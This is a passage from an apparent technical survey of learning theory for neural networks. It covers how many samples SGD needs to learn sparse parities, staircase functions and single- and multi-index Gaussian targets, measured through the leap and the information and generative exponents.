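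The theorem concerns parities of many inputs, not the sparse case, where k stays fixed as d grows. Its constants are large, so with 2,000 inputs, 100 neurons, 1,000 steps and noise of variance 1, it applies only to parities of about 1,500 inputs or more.

*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, February 2026) removes the artificial noise and analyses online SGD, with one sample per step, on targets that depend on a few directions of the input. For a single hidden neuron, each step changes the weight vector by −ηaₜxₜ, where xₜ is the current input and aₜ is a number. If the aₜ were constant and the inputs Gaussian, the weights would follow a random walk with no preferred direction, and their alignment with any given direction would stay near 1/√d.

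In real training, aₜ depends on the current input and all earlier ones. The proof shows that the alignment still stays small for a long time if the population gradient is weak when the alignment is small, and if rare, very large gradients do not dominate the updates. A "gradient condition number" measures the second condition by comparing the largest possible squared gradient with the average squared gradient in the weakest direction.

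If each step contributes a signal of size s and random noise of constant size, then after T steps the signal adds up to Ts and the noise to only about √T, so the signal dominates after about 1/s² steps. For a target with information exponent q (the lowest positive degree of a Hermite polynomial with which it correlates), s is about d^(−(q−1)/2) at the initial alignment. SGD therefore needs about d^(q−1) samples, and at least about d when q is 1 or 2, up to logarithmic factors.

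A second theorem covers the periodic target sin(⟨u, x⟩), where u has length √d. A two-layer network of polynomial width makes almost no progress for exp(d^(1/3)) steps. This number grows faster than any polynomial in d, but it is only about 22,000 when d = 1,000.

Both theorems use the correlation loss and limit the step size, and the two-layer versions give every neuron the same fixed output weight. The version for general networks requires d to exceed the square of the first layer's width and assumes that the gradient condition number stays bounded. The parity-learning network of Abbe and Sandon violates that assumption because some of its gradients vanish during training. It is not known whether only contrived networks violate it.

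Barzilai and Shamir also describe a problem for which a query bound greatly overstates the number of steps SGD needs. One of d = 1,000,000 inputs always equals the label, and the rest are random. About 30 samples are enough to identify that input, and an earlier result shows that SGD on a sparsely connected two-layer network needs a number of steps proportional to log d. But if queries return vectors with a worst-case error of length τ, the lower bound is τ²d/2 queries, which is 5,000 for τ = 0.1.

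The discrepancy comes from how the error is distributed across coordinates. The average of yx/√d has a signal of size 1/√d in a single coordinate, and a worst-case error can cancel it exactly. Sampling noise spreads over all the coordinates and is only about 1/√(nd) in each, so relatively few samples are enough to identify the correct input. A query lower bound is therefore evidence that SGD will struggle, but proving that it does requires a separate argument about sampling noise.

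### Noise that helps a proof

Injected noise can also make it easier to prove that training succeeds. Mean-field Langevin dynamics trains a two-layer network under the mean-field scaling and adds fresh Gaussian noise to the weights at every gradient step. Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023) apply this method to k-sparse parities in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, using a fixed training set and reducing the noise over several rounds.

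The network's output is an average over neurons, so it is linear in their distribution. A convex loss on the output is therefore convex in that distribution, even though it is not convex in the weights. The noise has the same effect as a penalty on distributions far from a Gaussian. With this penalty, a single distribution minimizes the loss, and an infinitely wide network converges to it exponentially fast. The penalty also limits overfitting, because networks whose neuron distribution stays close to the Gaussian have little capacity to fit random labels.

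The resulting classification error is at most about k²(log k)²d/n, up to further logarithmic factors. For fixed k, the number of samples needed for a given error is thus nearly proportional to d, compared with dᵏ for kernel methods. Given on the order of d² samples, the network classifies every input correctly with high probability.

The required width and number of steps are both exponential in k²(log k)²d. For d = 100 and k = 4, the exponent is about 3,000 times an unspecified constant. The low sample count is consistent with the query argument, which allows less precise answers if there are more queries. With a tolerance of 1/√d, corresponding to about d samples, that argument requires only about dᵏ⁻¹ queries. The exponential width and number of steps may therefore be artefacts of the proof, and Suzuki and colleagues leave open whether polynomial width and time are enough for ordinary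 noisy gradient descent.

Their experiments, which cover only k = 2, suggest that much smaller networks can work. With 2,000 neurons and up to 150 inputs, test accuracy rose above chance once n was roughly proportional to d and was nearly perfect once n was proportional to d². In simulations on sparse parities in *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), a moderate amount of injected noise let learning begin with fewer samples.

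Structure in the inputs can further reduce the required sample size and width. *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning* (Nitanda and colleagues) shows that both decrease if the inputs vary most along the coordinates that determine the parity. For more general targets that depend on a few directions, *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu, 2024) proves that the sample size grows almost linearly with an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than d when the inputs have such structure.

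## Staircase functions and the leap

The parity x₁x₂x₃x₄ is hard for gradient-based training because no smaller group of its inputs correlates with the label. Adding three simpler terms gives a staircase function:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

The staircase depends on the same four inputs as the parity and has the same degree, so a kernel method still needs about d⁴ samples. Online SGD on a two-layer network, however, needs about d samples for the staircase and about d³ for the parity.

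### How each input reveals the next

On uniform ±1 inputs, the average of the staircase label times x₁ is 1, while x₂, x₃ and x₄ have no correlation with the label. Training therefore picks up x₁ first. Suppose some hidden neurons are then active mainly when x₁ = 1. On those inputs the label equals

1 + x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄

so x₂ now correlates with it. When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the label is 2 + x₃ + x₃x₄, which exposes x₃. When x₃ = 1 as well, it is 3 + x₄. The parity offers no such sequence. Even on inputs with x₁ = 1 it equals x₂x₃x₄, and neither one nor two of these inputs correlate with that product.

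The gradients show the same thing. Early in layerwise training, the term x₁x₂x₃x₄ pushes a neuron's weight w₄ in proportion to the average of x₁x₂x₃σ′(⟨w, x⟩). For a smooth activation, that average is roughly a constant times w₁w₂w₃. The initial weights have size 1/√d, so for both targets the push is about d^(−3/2), or 0.001 when d = 100. In the staircase, though, the term x₁ pushes w₁ with constant strength. Once w₁ has grown, the term x₁x₂ pushes w₂ with constant strength, and so on until w₁w₂w₃ is no longer small. In the parity, each of the four weights can grow quickly only after the other three have grown.

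Even when the expected gradient on a weight has constant size, moving that weight a constant distance takes about d steps. The gradient from a single sample has length about √d and is mostly noise. With step size η, the movement takes about 1/η steps, during which the noise moves the whole weight vector by about √(ηd). Keeping this displacement bounded requires η to be at most about 1/d.

*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) compared a degree-10 staircase on 30 inputs with the parity of the same ten inputs. The experiments used ordinary SGD on a five-layer residual network with 40 neurons per layer. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, and the network's Fourier coefficients rose in order of degree. With the same settings, it learned nothing about the parity.

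### Staircases, merged staircases and leaps

Three successive definitions describe which targets have this kind of structure, each using the sets of inputs that appear as terms in the target's Fourier expansion.

The 2021 staircase property requires that every set of two or more inputs in the target's expansion contain another set in the expansion with one input fewer. The nonzero coefficients must also have absolute values between 1/M and M for some constant M. A deep network can provably learn such targets in time and samples polynomial in d, M and the number of terms. The network has sparse random connections and neurons that square their weighted sums. The algorithm trains one neuron at a time, adding noise before training each neuron and deleting its small weights afterwards.

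Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, relax the condition. A target has the merged-staircase property if its sets can be ordered so that each contains at most one input absent from all earlier sets. A set's other inputs can come from several earlier sets, so it need not contain any earlier set in full.

The leap, which Abbe and colleagues defined in 2023, turns this condition into a number. Each ordering of the sets has a maximum number of new inputs that any one set adds. The leap is the smallest such maximum over all orderings. Targets with leap 1 are exactly those with the merged-staircase property.

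| Target | New inputs, in the best order | Leap | Predicted SGD steps, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | d |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ | 1, 1, 2 | 2 | d |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄ | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | d² |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ |

The second target is a merged staircase but lacks the 2021 property, because it has no term that is a product of exactly three of the inputs in x₁x₂x₃x₄. The third narrowly fails to be a merged staircase. An extra term can make a target easier to learn, and adding x₂x₃ to this one would lower its leap to 1, since x₃ could then enter alongside x₂, and x₄ alongside x₃.

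### What samples proportional to d can achieve

The 2022 theorem is about which functions a two-layer network in the mean-field scaling can learn when trained by SGD on fresh batches. Learning here means that, for every accuracy ε, some constant times d samples is enough for all large d, whichever inputs are relevant. The merged-staircase property is necessary for this and nearly sufficient.

The proof takes d to infinity while the number of relevant inputs, k, stays fixed. In this limit, the irrelevant inputs act on each neuron like a single Gaussian noise term. Each neuron then has only k + 2 parameters: its output weight, its k relevant weights, and the size of the noise. The relevant weights start at zero because 1/√d tends to zero.

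The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has leap 2. The gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₃, and the gradient for w₃ is proportional to w₂. Both weights start at zero, so they stay there, and the network never learns the term x₁x₂x₃. Its loss never falls below 1, which is half the variance of the target. The same argument applies to every target with a leap above 1 and to any schedule of step sizes, so it covers both joint and layerwise training of the two layers.

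With finite d, the weights start near 1/√d and can eventually escape. In simulations with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues saw this happen after roughly 10,000 samples for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has leap 2, and after roughly 250,000 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has leap 3. The function with the larger leap needed more samples, as expected, but measurements at a single value of d cannot confirm the exponents.

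The proof of sufficiency uses layerwise training. The first phase trains the hidden weights while the output weights stay fixed. The second phase is a linear problem, and it succeeds if the learned features can represent every function of the k relevant inputs. This depends on a determinant, which the proof reduces to a polynomial in the target's coefficients. The polynomial is not identically zero, so it is zero only on a set of coefficients with zero volume. Gradient descent therefore learns almost every merged staircase, meaning that it succeeds with probability 1 when the coefficients are drawn from a continuous distribution.

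The theorem for general merged staircases uses an unusual activation, (1 + z)^L, modified to stay bounded for large z. The exponent is L = 2^(8k), which is about 17 million for k = 3 relevant inputs. An appendix extends the result to other smooth activations under a technical condition. For simple staircases, such as the one in the first row of the table, the theorem holds for every choice of nonzero coefficients and needs only a sufficiently smooth activation with nonzero derivatives at zero.

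### Symmetric targets and large constants

The known exceptions come from symmetry. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ has leap 1, and swapping both x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves it unchanged. In the limiting dynamics, every neuron starts with zero weights on these inputs, so the symmetry keeps w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄ throughout training.

The network must then give x₁x₃, x₂x₃, x₁x₄ and x₂x₄ the same coefficient c, whereas the target's coefficients are 1, 0, 0 and 1. These four terms contribute 2(1 − c)² + 2c² to the loss, which is at least 1 for any c. At least a quarter of the target's variance therefore remains unexplained, however long training continues.

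Symmetry between inputs does not always prevent learning. Training learns x₁ + x₂, for example, because the two weights should be equal. The case of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, which has the same symmetry as the majority of three bits, is less clear. All three weights stay equal, so the neurons depend on the inputs only through their sum X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. A network restricted in this way can still represent the target, which equals (X³ − X)/6, but training failed to reach it in simulations of the limiting dynamics. Training succeeded when the coefficients of x₂ and x₃ were changed to 0.99 and 1.01. Giving each input its own random learning rate might also work.

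A more serious limitation is that the sample bound Abbe and colleagues get from their proof method grows like e^(e^k) times d. For k = 4, e^(e^k) is already about 5 × 10²³. A factor exponential in k suffices if every relevant input also appears as a term on its own, and they conjecture that two-layer networks cannot avoid exponential growth in k.

The network must therefore both find the relevant inputs and fit a function of them. In one of the 2023 experiments, with 50 Gaussian inputs and the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a two-layer network of width 1,000 quickly found the three inputs but had difficulty fitting the terms. A five-layer residual network reached a better fit sooner. Two layers can easily represent this target, so the advantage of depth here is in training.

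### Larger leaps and saddle-to-saddle training

For larger leaps, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that online SGD needs d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors and a power of 1/ε. The conjecture covers fully connected networks of polynomial size whose initial weights have no preferred direction. It applies to Gaussian and ±1 inputs, a fixed number of relevant inputs, and almost every choice of coefficients.

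To derive the exponent, suppose training has to find k inputs together, and let α be the size of a neuron's weights on them.

1. Each weight grows by about ηα^(k−1) per step, because its push is proportional to the product of the other k − 1 weights.
2. Growth is slowest at the start, where α is about 1/√d. For k ≥ 3, reaching constant size takes T steps, where ηT is about d^((k−2)/2).
3. Over these steps, noise moves each weight by about η√T. This has to stay below the initial size 1/√d.
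4. Combining the two conditions gives T of about d^(k−1).

For k = 2, growth is exponential, so the waiting time exceeds d only by logarithmic factors.

Because growth is slow and then sudden, the loss curve has long plateaus followed by sharp drops. On a plateau the network is near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero although the loss can still fall in some directions. Once the network finds the next inputs, it fits the terms that contain them and approaches another saddle. Abbe and colleagues showed this saddle-to-saddle behaviour with 300 neurons, 100 inputs and the target

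x₁ + x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₉ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₄

Ordinary SGD on both layers learned the four terms in order. Their leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5, and learning them took roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, respectively.

The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It assumes Gaussian inputs, where an input that enters through a degree-m Hermite polynomial counts m times towards the leap. The main theorem covers nested terms, where each term contains the previous one and adds at least 2 to this count. The layers are trained one at a time, with the projection that keeps the first-layer weights bounded. Under these conditions, the first layer finds all the relevant inputs in about d^(leap − 1) steps. The proof that the second layer then fits the target covers only sums of plain products, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, and uses a specially chosen activation. For ±1 inputs, the paper leaves the upper bound for leaps above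 1 as a conjecture.

The theorem also gives the wrong length for some plateaus. It uses a single step size, small enough for the largest leap, which slows the earlier stages. If a leap of 2 precedes a leap of 4, the proof gives about d² steps for the first stage instead of d. Adjusting the step size between stages removes this discrepancy when the leaps increase, but the case of decreasing leaps is open. In the experiments, a constant step size was enough.

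Correlational query algorithms need a budget of at least order d^leap for ±1 inputs. This matches the conjecture for leaps of 2 or more, since each SGD step computes d derivatives per neuron. For Gaussian inputs, the proved lower bound is only d^(leap/2). Like other query bounds, these do not prove that online SGD needs this many steps.

A simpler, non-rigorous model reproduces much of the staircase shape. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) replaces the network with one strength aᵢ for each relevant input and one output coefficient b for each term. The model's coefficient for x₁x₂ is proportional to b₁₂a₁a₂, so when a₁ grows to fit the term x₁, it also speeds up the learning of x₁x₂. On Gaussian inputs with unequal variances, the loss of two-layer networks trained on staircases of up to three terms roughly followed the predicted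 curves, dropping at about the predicted times. The model treats all neurons alike, and its predictions are less accurate for targets that require neurons to specialise.

### How the loss function changes the leap

The leap defined so far depends on the squared loss, whose gradient measures correlations with the label itself. Other losses measure correlations with functions of the label, which can reveal smaller groups of inputs. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) generalises the leap to these losses.

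For ±1 inputs, they call a set of relevant inputs detectable if the product of those inputs correlates with T(y) for some allowed function T. The leap is then the largest number of new inputs needed at once when the detectable sets are combined in the best order to cover all the relevant inputs. The allowed functions depend on the type of query:

- Correlational queries allow only T(y) = y, and gradients of the squared loss give the same detectable sets.
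- Gradients of the absolute loss |f(x) − y| allow the sign of y − u for any prediction u.
- General statistical queries allow every function of y with finite average square.

The fourth target in the table shows the effect:

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄

No single input or pair correlates with y, so y has leap 3 under the squared loss. Under the absolute loss, when the network's output is zero, the gradient depends on the sign of y. Among the 16 patterns of the four inputs, y is 4 when all of them are +1, −2 when exactly one is −1, 0 when two are, 2 when three are, and −4 when all four are. Summing x₁ times the sign of y over the 16 patterns gives 1 − 2 + 0 − 2 + 1 = −2, so the average is −1/8. For an irrelevant input, the average is zero. Each relevant input is therefore detectable by itself, and the leap falls from 3 to 1.

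Joshi and colleagues prove that the absolute loss always gives the same leap as general statistical queries, because sign functions with different thresholds can be combined to approximate any function of y. Their main theorem states that, for each type of query, it is necessary and sufficient for the number of queries divided by the squared tolerance to be of order d^leap, where the leap is the one for that type.

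Changing the loss cannot help with parities, because general queries are no more powerful than correlational ones when the labels are ±1. For example, x₁x₂x₃x₄ still has leap 4.

The same framework measures how much a learner gains from acting on earlier answers. If the learner must choose all its queries in advance, the exponent is found by taking the smallest detectable set containing each input, and it equals the size of the largest of these sets. For the four-term staircase under the squared loss, x₄ appears only in the last term, so the exponent rises from 1 to 4 and the staircase loses its advantage over a parity. Choosing all queries in advance roughly corresponds to a single gradient step, so a proof that analyses only one step can miss this advantage. Under the absolute loss, the exponent stays at 1 because the staircase label equals 4 only when all four inputs are +1, which makes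 x₄ detectable by itself.

For SGD, Joshi and colleagues prove a correspondence only for the distinction between leap 1 and larger leaps. On ±1 inputs, a two-layer network in the mean-field regime can learn in order d steps if the leap for its loss is 1, and otherwise remains near a saddle for that long. For larger leaps, the query exponents are only a guide to how hard learning is for SGD, partly because the query model allows gradients of arbitrary models. The exponents also may not apply when training reuses samples, because even with the squared loss, several gradients computed on the same batch can provide more information than correlational queries can.

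## Targets that depend on a few directions

For Gaussian inputs, the simplest target with a hidden direction is the single-index model

y = g(⟨u, x⟩)

where u is an unknown vector of length 1 and g, the link function, turns a single number into a label. Once a learner knows u, fitting g is a one-dimensional problem, so most of the cost lies in finding u.

Let z stand for ⟨u, x⟩, a standard normal variable. We measure a neuron's progress by its overlap m = ⟨w, u⟩, where w is its weight vector, also of length 1. A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d with u, or about 0.03 when d = 1,000. Weak recovery means raising the overlap to a constant that does not shrink as d grows, and strong recovery means bringing it close to 1.

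### The information exponent

Suppose the network is a single neuron with activation g, trained on the correlation loss −y·g(⟨w, x⟩). Write g as a sum of Hermite polynomials, scaled to have average square 1, with coefficients c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on. The degree-i polynomial of z and the degree-j polynomial of ⟨w, x⟩ have correlation mⁱ if i = j and zero otherwise, so the population loss is

−(c₀² + c₁²m + c₂²m² + c₃²m³ + …)

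When m is small, the lowest power of m with a nonzero coefficient dominates. Its degree is the information exponent, q.

The functions z³ and z³ − 3z have different exponents. The average of z³ · z is 3, so z³ has exponent 1. Subtracting 3z makes this average zero, and z³ − 3z is the Hermite polynomial of degree 3, so its exponent is 3. The ReLU has exponent 1, while z² and |z| have exponent 2.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proved that online SGD needs d^max(q−1, 1) samples, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 1,000, that is on the order of a thousand samples for z³ and a million for z³ − 3z.

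### How the overlap grows

Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short heuristic derivation. Each step of online SGD moves w along the negative gradient from one fresh sample, then rescales w to length 1. Up to constants:

1. The average gradient pulls w towards u with strength m^(q−1), because the leading term of the loss is proportional to m^q. A step of size η adds about ηm^(q−1) to the overlap.
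2. Adding the gradient from a single sample, which has length about √d, lengthens w, and the rescaling then shrinks the overlap by about η²dm/2.
3. The gain exceeds the loss only if η is at most about m^(q−2)/d. With the best step size, the net gain per step is about m^(2q−3)/d.
4. Starting from m = 1/√d, this growth takes about d steps to reach a constant overlap if q = 1, d log d steps if q = 2, and d^(q−1) steps if q ≥ 3.

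Gradient descent spends most of this time leaving the starting region. For q = 3, the overlap m grows by m³/d per step, so each doubling takes a quarter as long as the one before. The first doubling uses about three quarters of the samples.

Ben Arous and colleagues make the argument rigorous with a constant step size. Strong recovery succeeds if n exceeds d for q = 1, d(log d)² for q = 2, or d^(q−1)(log d)² for q ≥ 3, by a large enough factor. If n is much smaller than d, d log d or d^(q−1) in these three cases, the overlap stays near zero for a wide range of step sizes. The theorem assumes a positive initial overlap, which has probability one half. For an even g the sign does not matter, because u and −u give the same labels.

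After weak recovery, about d more samples are enough for any q. In simulations with d = 3,000 and the target z³ − 3z, runs that started from an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly, within 1.5 million samples. Runs from random starts took almost all of their 90 million samples to reach a noticeable overlap.

These results assume that the neuron's activation matches the link function. If the activation has different Hermite coefficients b₁, b₂, …, the products cⱼbⱼ replace cⱼ² in the loss, and they can be zero or negative. A linear neuron trained on the target z² − 1 has a constant population loss, so training never recovers u. If c₂b₂ = 1, c₄b₄ = −1 and the other products are zero, the loss is −m² + m⁴, and the overlap m rises to 1/√2 and stops there, which is weak recovery without strong recovery.

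### Smoothing the loss

Lower bounds for correlational queries suggest that d^(q/2) samples might be enough, which is fewer than online SGD needs when q ≥ 3. Damian and colleagues reach this number by replacing the loss at w with its average over the vectors w + λv, rescaled to length 1, where v is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. The smoothing parameter λ can be as large as d^(1/4), so the average covers points far from w.

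For q = 3, smoothing replaces m³ in the population loss by approximately

(m³ + 3mλ²/d) / λ³

The new term is linear in the overlap m, so its slope stays the same however small m is. At a random start, m² is about 1/d. Without the new term, the expression in brackets has a slope of about 3/d there. With λ = d^(1/4), the new term raises the slope to about 3/√d. Dividing by λ³ weakens the signal, but smoothing reduces the gradient noise by at least the same factor.

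Smoothing therefore makes the signal about √d times stronger relative to the noise at the start, and it keeps helping until the overlap reaches about d^(−1/4). For q = 3, the number of samples needed falls from d² to d^(3/2), or from a million to about 32,000 when d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. For general q ≥ 3, it is d^(q/2), plus about d/ε to reach a loss of ε.

In experiments with q = 3, 4 and 5 and d between 256 and 8,192, the number of samples needed grew as a power of d close to the predicted one. The proof covers a single neuron and assumes that g is known and that the initial overlap is positive and at least of order 1/√d. Ordinary training does not smooth the loss explicitly, but Damian and colleagues conjecture that the noise in minibatch SGD has a similar effect if the batch size and step size are well chosen.

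### Transforming the labels

Both methods so far use only correlations with y itself. Using other functions of y, a learner can find u from far fewer samples. The label y = z³ − 3z exceeds 2 exactly when z exceeds 2, which happens for about 2.3% of samples. The average input among these samples points along u and has length about 2.4. A learner can therefore find u by averaging only the inputs with y > 2, which takes a total number of samples proportional to d.

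Keeping only large labels is one example of applying a function T to the label y. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (2024) introduced the generative exponent, q*, which is the lowest information exponent that T(y) can have over all functions T for which T(y)² has a finite mean. Bruna and Hsu relate it to inverse regression, an older idea in statistics that studies the distribution of the inputs given the label instead of the label given the inputs.

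Raising the label to a power can also lower the exponent. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of y²(z² − 1) is 36, so squaring the label lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. The average of y³z is 324, so cubing the label lowers it to 1.

For any non-constant polynomial g, the generative exponent is 2 if g is even and 1 otherwise. If g is even, z and −z have the same label, so no function of the label can correlate with z.

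Some non-polynomial functions have larger generative exponents, such as y = z²exp(−z²), whose exponent is 4. This function is even, so no transformation of the label correlates with an odd power of z. Each label strictly between 0 and the maximum comes from one value of z² below 1 and one above 1, and their probabilities balance so that z² averages exactly 1 given the label. So no transformation of the label correlates with z² − 1 either.

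Statistical query algorithms need about d^max(q*/2, 1) samples, by the usual conversion from tolerance to sample size, and a spectral algorithm succeeds with about that many. When q* > 2, efficient algorithms therefore appear to need far more than the roughly d samples that are enough to determine u.

### Using each batch twice

Gradient descent can transform labels without any change to the loss function. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with a neuron that starts at w = 0 and takes two steps on the same sample. Considering only the part of the gradient that contains the label, the first step gives

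w = ησ′(0)y·x

The neuron's input on that sample is now ησ′(0)y‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the squared length of x and is close to d. The second step adds

ηy·σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖²y)·x

If η is about 1/d, the expression in brackets is a constant times y. The second step therefore multiplies x by a nonlinear function of the label, and expanding σ′ as a power series produces terms in y, y², y³ and so on. If the second step used a fresh sample x′, ⟨x, x′⟩ would replace ‖x‖². This inner product is only about √d in size, so the neuron's input would be close to zero and the transformation of the label would almost disappear.

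Lee and colleagues prove that for every polynomial g, some power of the label has an information exponent of at most 2, or exactly 1 if g is not even. How high a power is needed to reach an exponent of at most 2 can be bounded using only the degree of g. Their two-layer network then learns the target from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, a power of 1/ε, and a constant that grows exponentially with the degree. Its width is about 1/ε, up to similar factors.

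The theorem uses a modified form of layerwise training. The hidden layer takes two steps on each sample, and then its weights move part of the way back to their earlier values, which limits the damage from rescaling. Each neuron has its own polynomial activation with random coefficients, so that some neurons have coefficients compatible with g. The output layer trains afterwards, with a penalty on large weights.

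One experiment used a standard ReLU network with 1,024 neurons and the target z³ − 3z. Full-batch gradient descent on a fixed training set reached a low test error with a sample size n roughly proportional to the input dimension d. Online SGD did not achieve even weak recovery with on the order of d² samples.

For targets with q* > 2, batch reuse needs about d^(q*−1) samples, more than the query bound. In *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine label transformations with random weight perturbations, which play the same role as smoothing. Their gradient-based algorithm for two-layer networks matches the query bound for every q*. In their experiment with z²exp(−z²), the number of samples needed grew roughly as d², as predicted.

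The table compares the four procedures, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Both exponents are 4 for z²exp(−z²), so batch reuse alone does not improve on online SGD for this function.

| Procedure | Samples (at least d) | z³ − 3z | z²exp(−z²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online SGD | d^(q−1) | d² | d³ |
| Online SGD on a smoothed loss | d^(q/2) | d^(3/2) | d² |
| Batch reuse | d^(q*−1) | d | d³ |
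| Label transformation with weight perturbation | d^(q*/2) | d | d² |

### When the learning rate decides

Reusing samples helps only if the steps are large enough. In batch reuse, the term containing yʲ has size proportional to (ηd)^(j−1), where η is the first of the two step sizes. For z³ − 3z, the untransformed label gives a signal of about m², which is about 1/d at a random start. The squared label gives about ηd·m, and the cubed label about (ηd)². Both fall below 1/d when η is smaller than about d^(−3/2), so the untransformed label's signal then dominates.

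Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, prove that the learning rate can produce such transitions. The number of samples needed for weak recovery depends on the information exponent when steps are small and on the generative exponent when they are large, and it interpolates between these two regimes. This may explain why the best known bounds for full-batch gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, still depend on the information exponent even though the method reuses all its data continuously.

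A large learning rate for the output layer can have the same effect without a second pass through the hidden layer. Tsiolis and colleagues update a neuron's output weight from a to a + ηyσ(⟨w, x⟩) before updating its hidden weights. The hidden gradient multiplies the new output weight by y, which creates a term in y². The network achieves weak recovery from nearly d samples if η is large enough, the activation is suitable, and g² has information exponent 1 or 2.

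### Reusing all the data

Label transformations cannot bring the exponent of an even target below 2, so they leave the logarithm in d log d. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, ask whether full-batch training can remove it. For y = z² and a neuron with the same quadratic activation, full-batch gradient flow on the correlation loss finds the top eigenvector of the matrix

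y₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + yₙxₙxₙᵀ

The strength of this matrix along u is the sum of z⁴ over the samples, or about 3n. But the sample with the largest label has a label of about 2 log n and an input of squared length about d, so it alone contributes about 2d log n along the direction of its input. If n is much smaller than d log d, such outliers dominate and the neuron does not align with u. Full-batch training therefore has no advantage here.

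Truncating the quadratic in both the target and the neuron removes the outliers. Full-batch gradient flow then achieves weak recovery from about d samples, while one-pass SGD still needs about d log d. Kovačević and colleagues also prove that full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from small weights, achieves strong recovery with about d samples and log d steps. Reusing the data saves only a factor of log d, which is about 14 when d is a million, and leaves the exponent of d unchanged.

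### Several hidden directions

In a multi-index target g(z₁, …, z_k), where z₁, …, z_k are the components of x along k perpendicular directions, finding some directions can make others easier to find, as with staircase functions. Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, extend the generative exponent to this setting:

1. Start with no known directions.
2. Find the lowest degree at which a polynomial in the unknown directions correlates with some function of the label and the known directions.
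3. Add all the directions that this degree reveals, and repeat until none remain.

The generative leap is the highest degree needed in any round. The target sign(z₁z₂z₃) has generative leap 3, because no function of the label correlates with a single direction or a pair. Adding z₁ to this target lowers the leap to 2, because the label then correlates with z₁ at degree 1. Once z₁ is known, subtracting it from the label and multiplying the result by sign(z₁) gives sign(z₂z₃), which correlates with the degree-2 term z₂z₃.

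The product y = z₁z₂z₃z₄ of Gaussian inputs also has generative leap 2, whereas the parity of four Boolean inputs has leap 4 for every loss. Gaussian inputs vary in magnitude, and each factor tends to be large when the product is large, so the average of y²(z₁² − 1) is 2 rather than 0. Boolean inputs always have magnitude 1, so the magnitude of their product contains no information about them.

When the target depends on a fixed number of directions and has a generative leap of q*, d^max(q*/2, 1) samples are necessary and sufficient to learn it, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound applies to algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data, a class believed to represent many efficient methods. The algorithm that achieves the bound uses eigenvectors and needs no prior knowledge of g, but it does not train a neural network. All polynomials of a few directions have a generative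 leap of at most 2, so about d samples are enough to learn them.

Networks can reach similar sample counts. In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) take a trial gradient step, compute a second gradient at the new point on the same sample, and apply it to the original weights. For polynomial targets, this achieves weak recovery in about d(log d)² samples. Some targets remain hard, including sparse parities such as sign(z₁z₂z₃). Weak recovery alone does not guarantee a small test error, because the network may still be missing some directions.

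### From recovery to a small test error

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, give a complete guarantee for a two-layer network. With layerwise gradient descent, its test error tends to zero using about d samples and d² computing time, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of d. The network does not need to know g, but the theorem makes several assumptions:

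- The target is a polynomial of fixed degree in a fixed number of directions.
- The activation is smooth and behaves like a quadratic near zero.
- The loss is convex in the prediction, with suitably bounded derivatives, and its derivative at a prediction of zero averages to zero over the labels.
- The average of that derivative times xxᵀ, which is a d × d matrix, has a positive eigenvalue for every hidden direction, and these eigenvalues are of comparable size.

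The eigenvalue condition is the most restrictive. It requires the derivative of the loss, which acts as a label transformation, to reveal all the hidden directions at once through quadratic correlations. With the squared loss, for example, the condition fails for z³ − 3z. The theorem also excludes targets where some directions can be detected only after the network has learned others, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how to extend the theorem to these targets.

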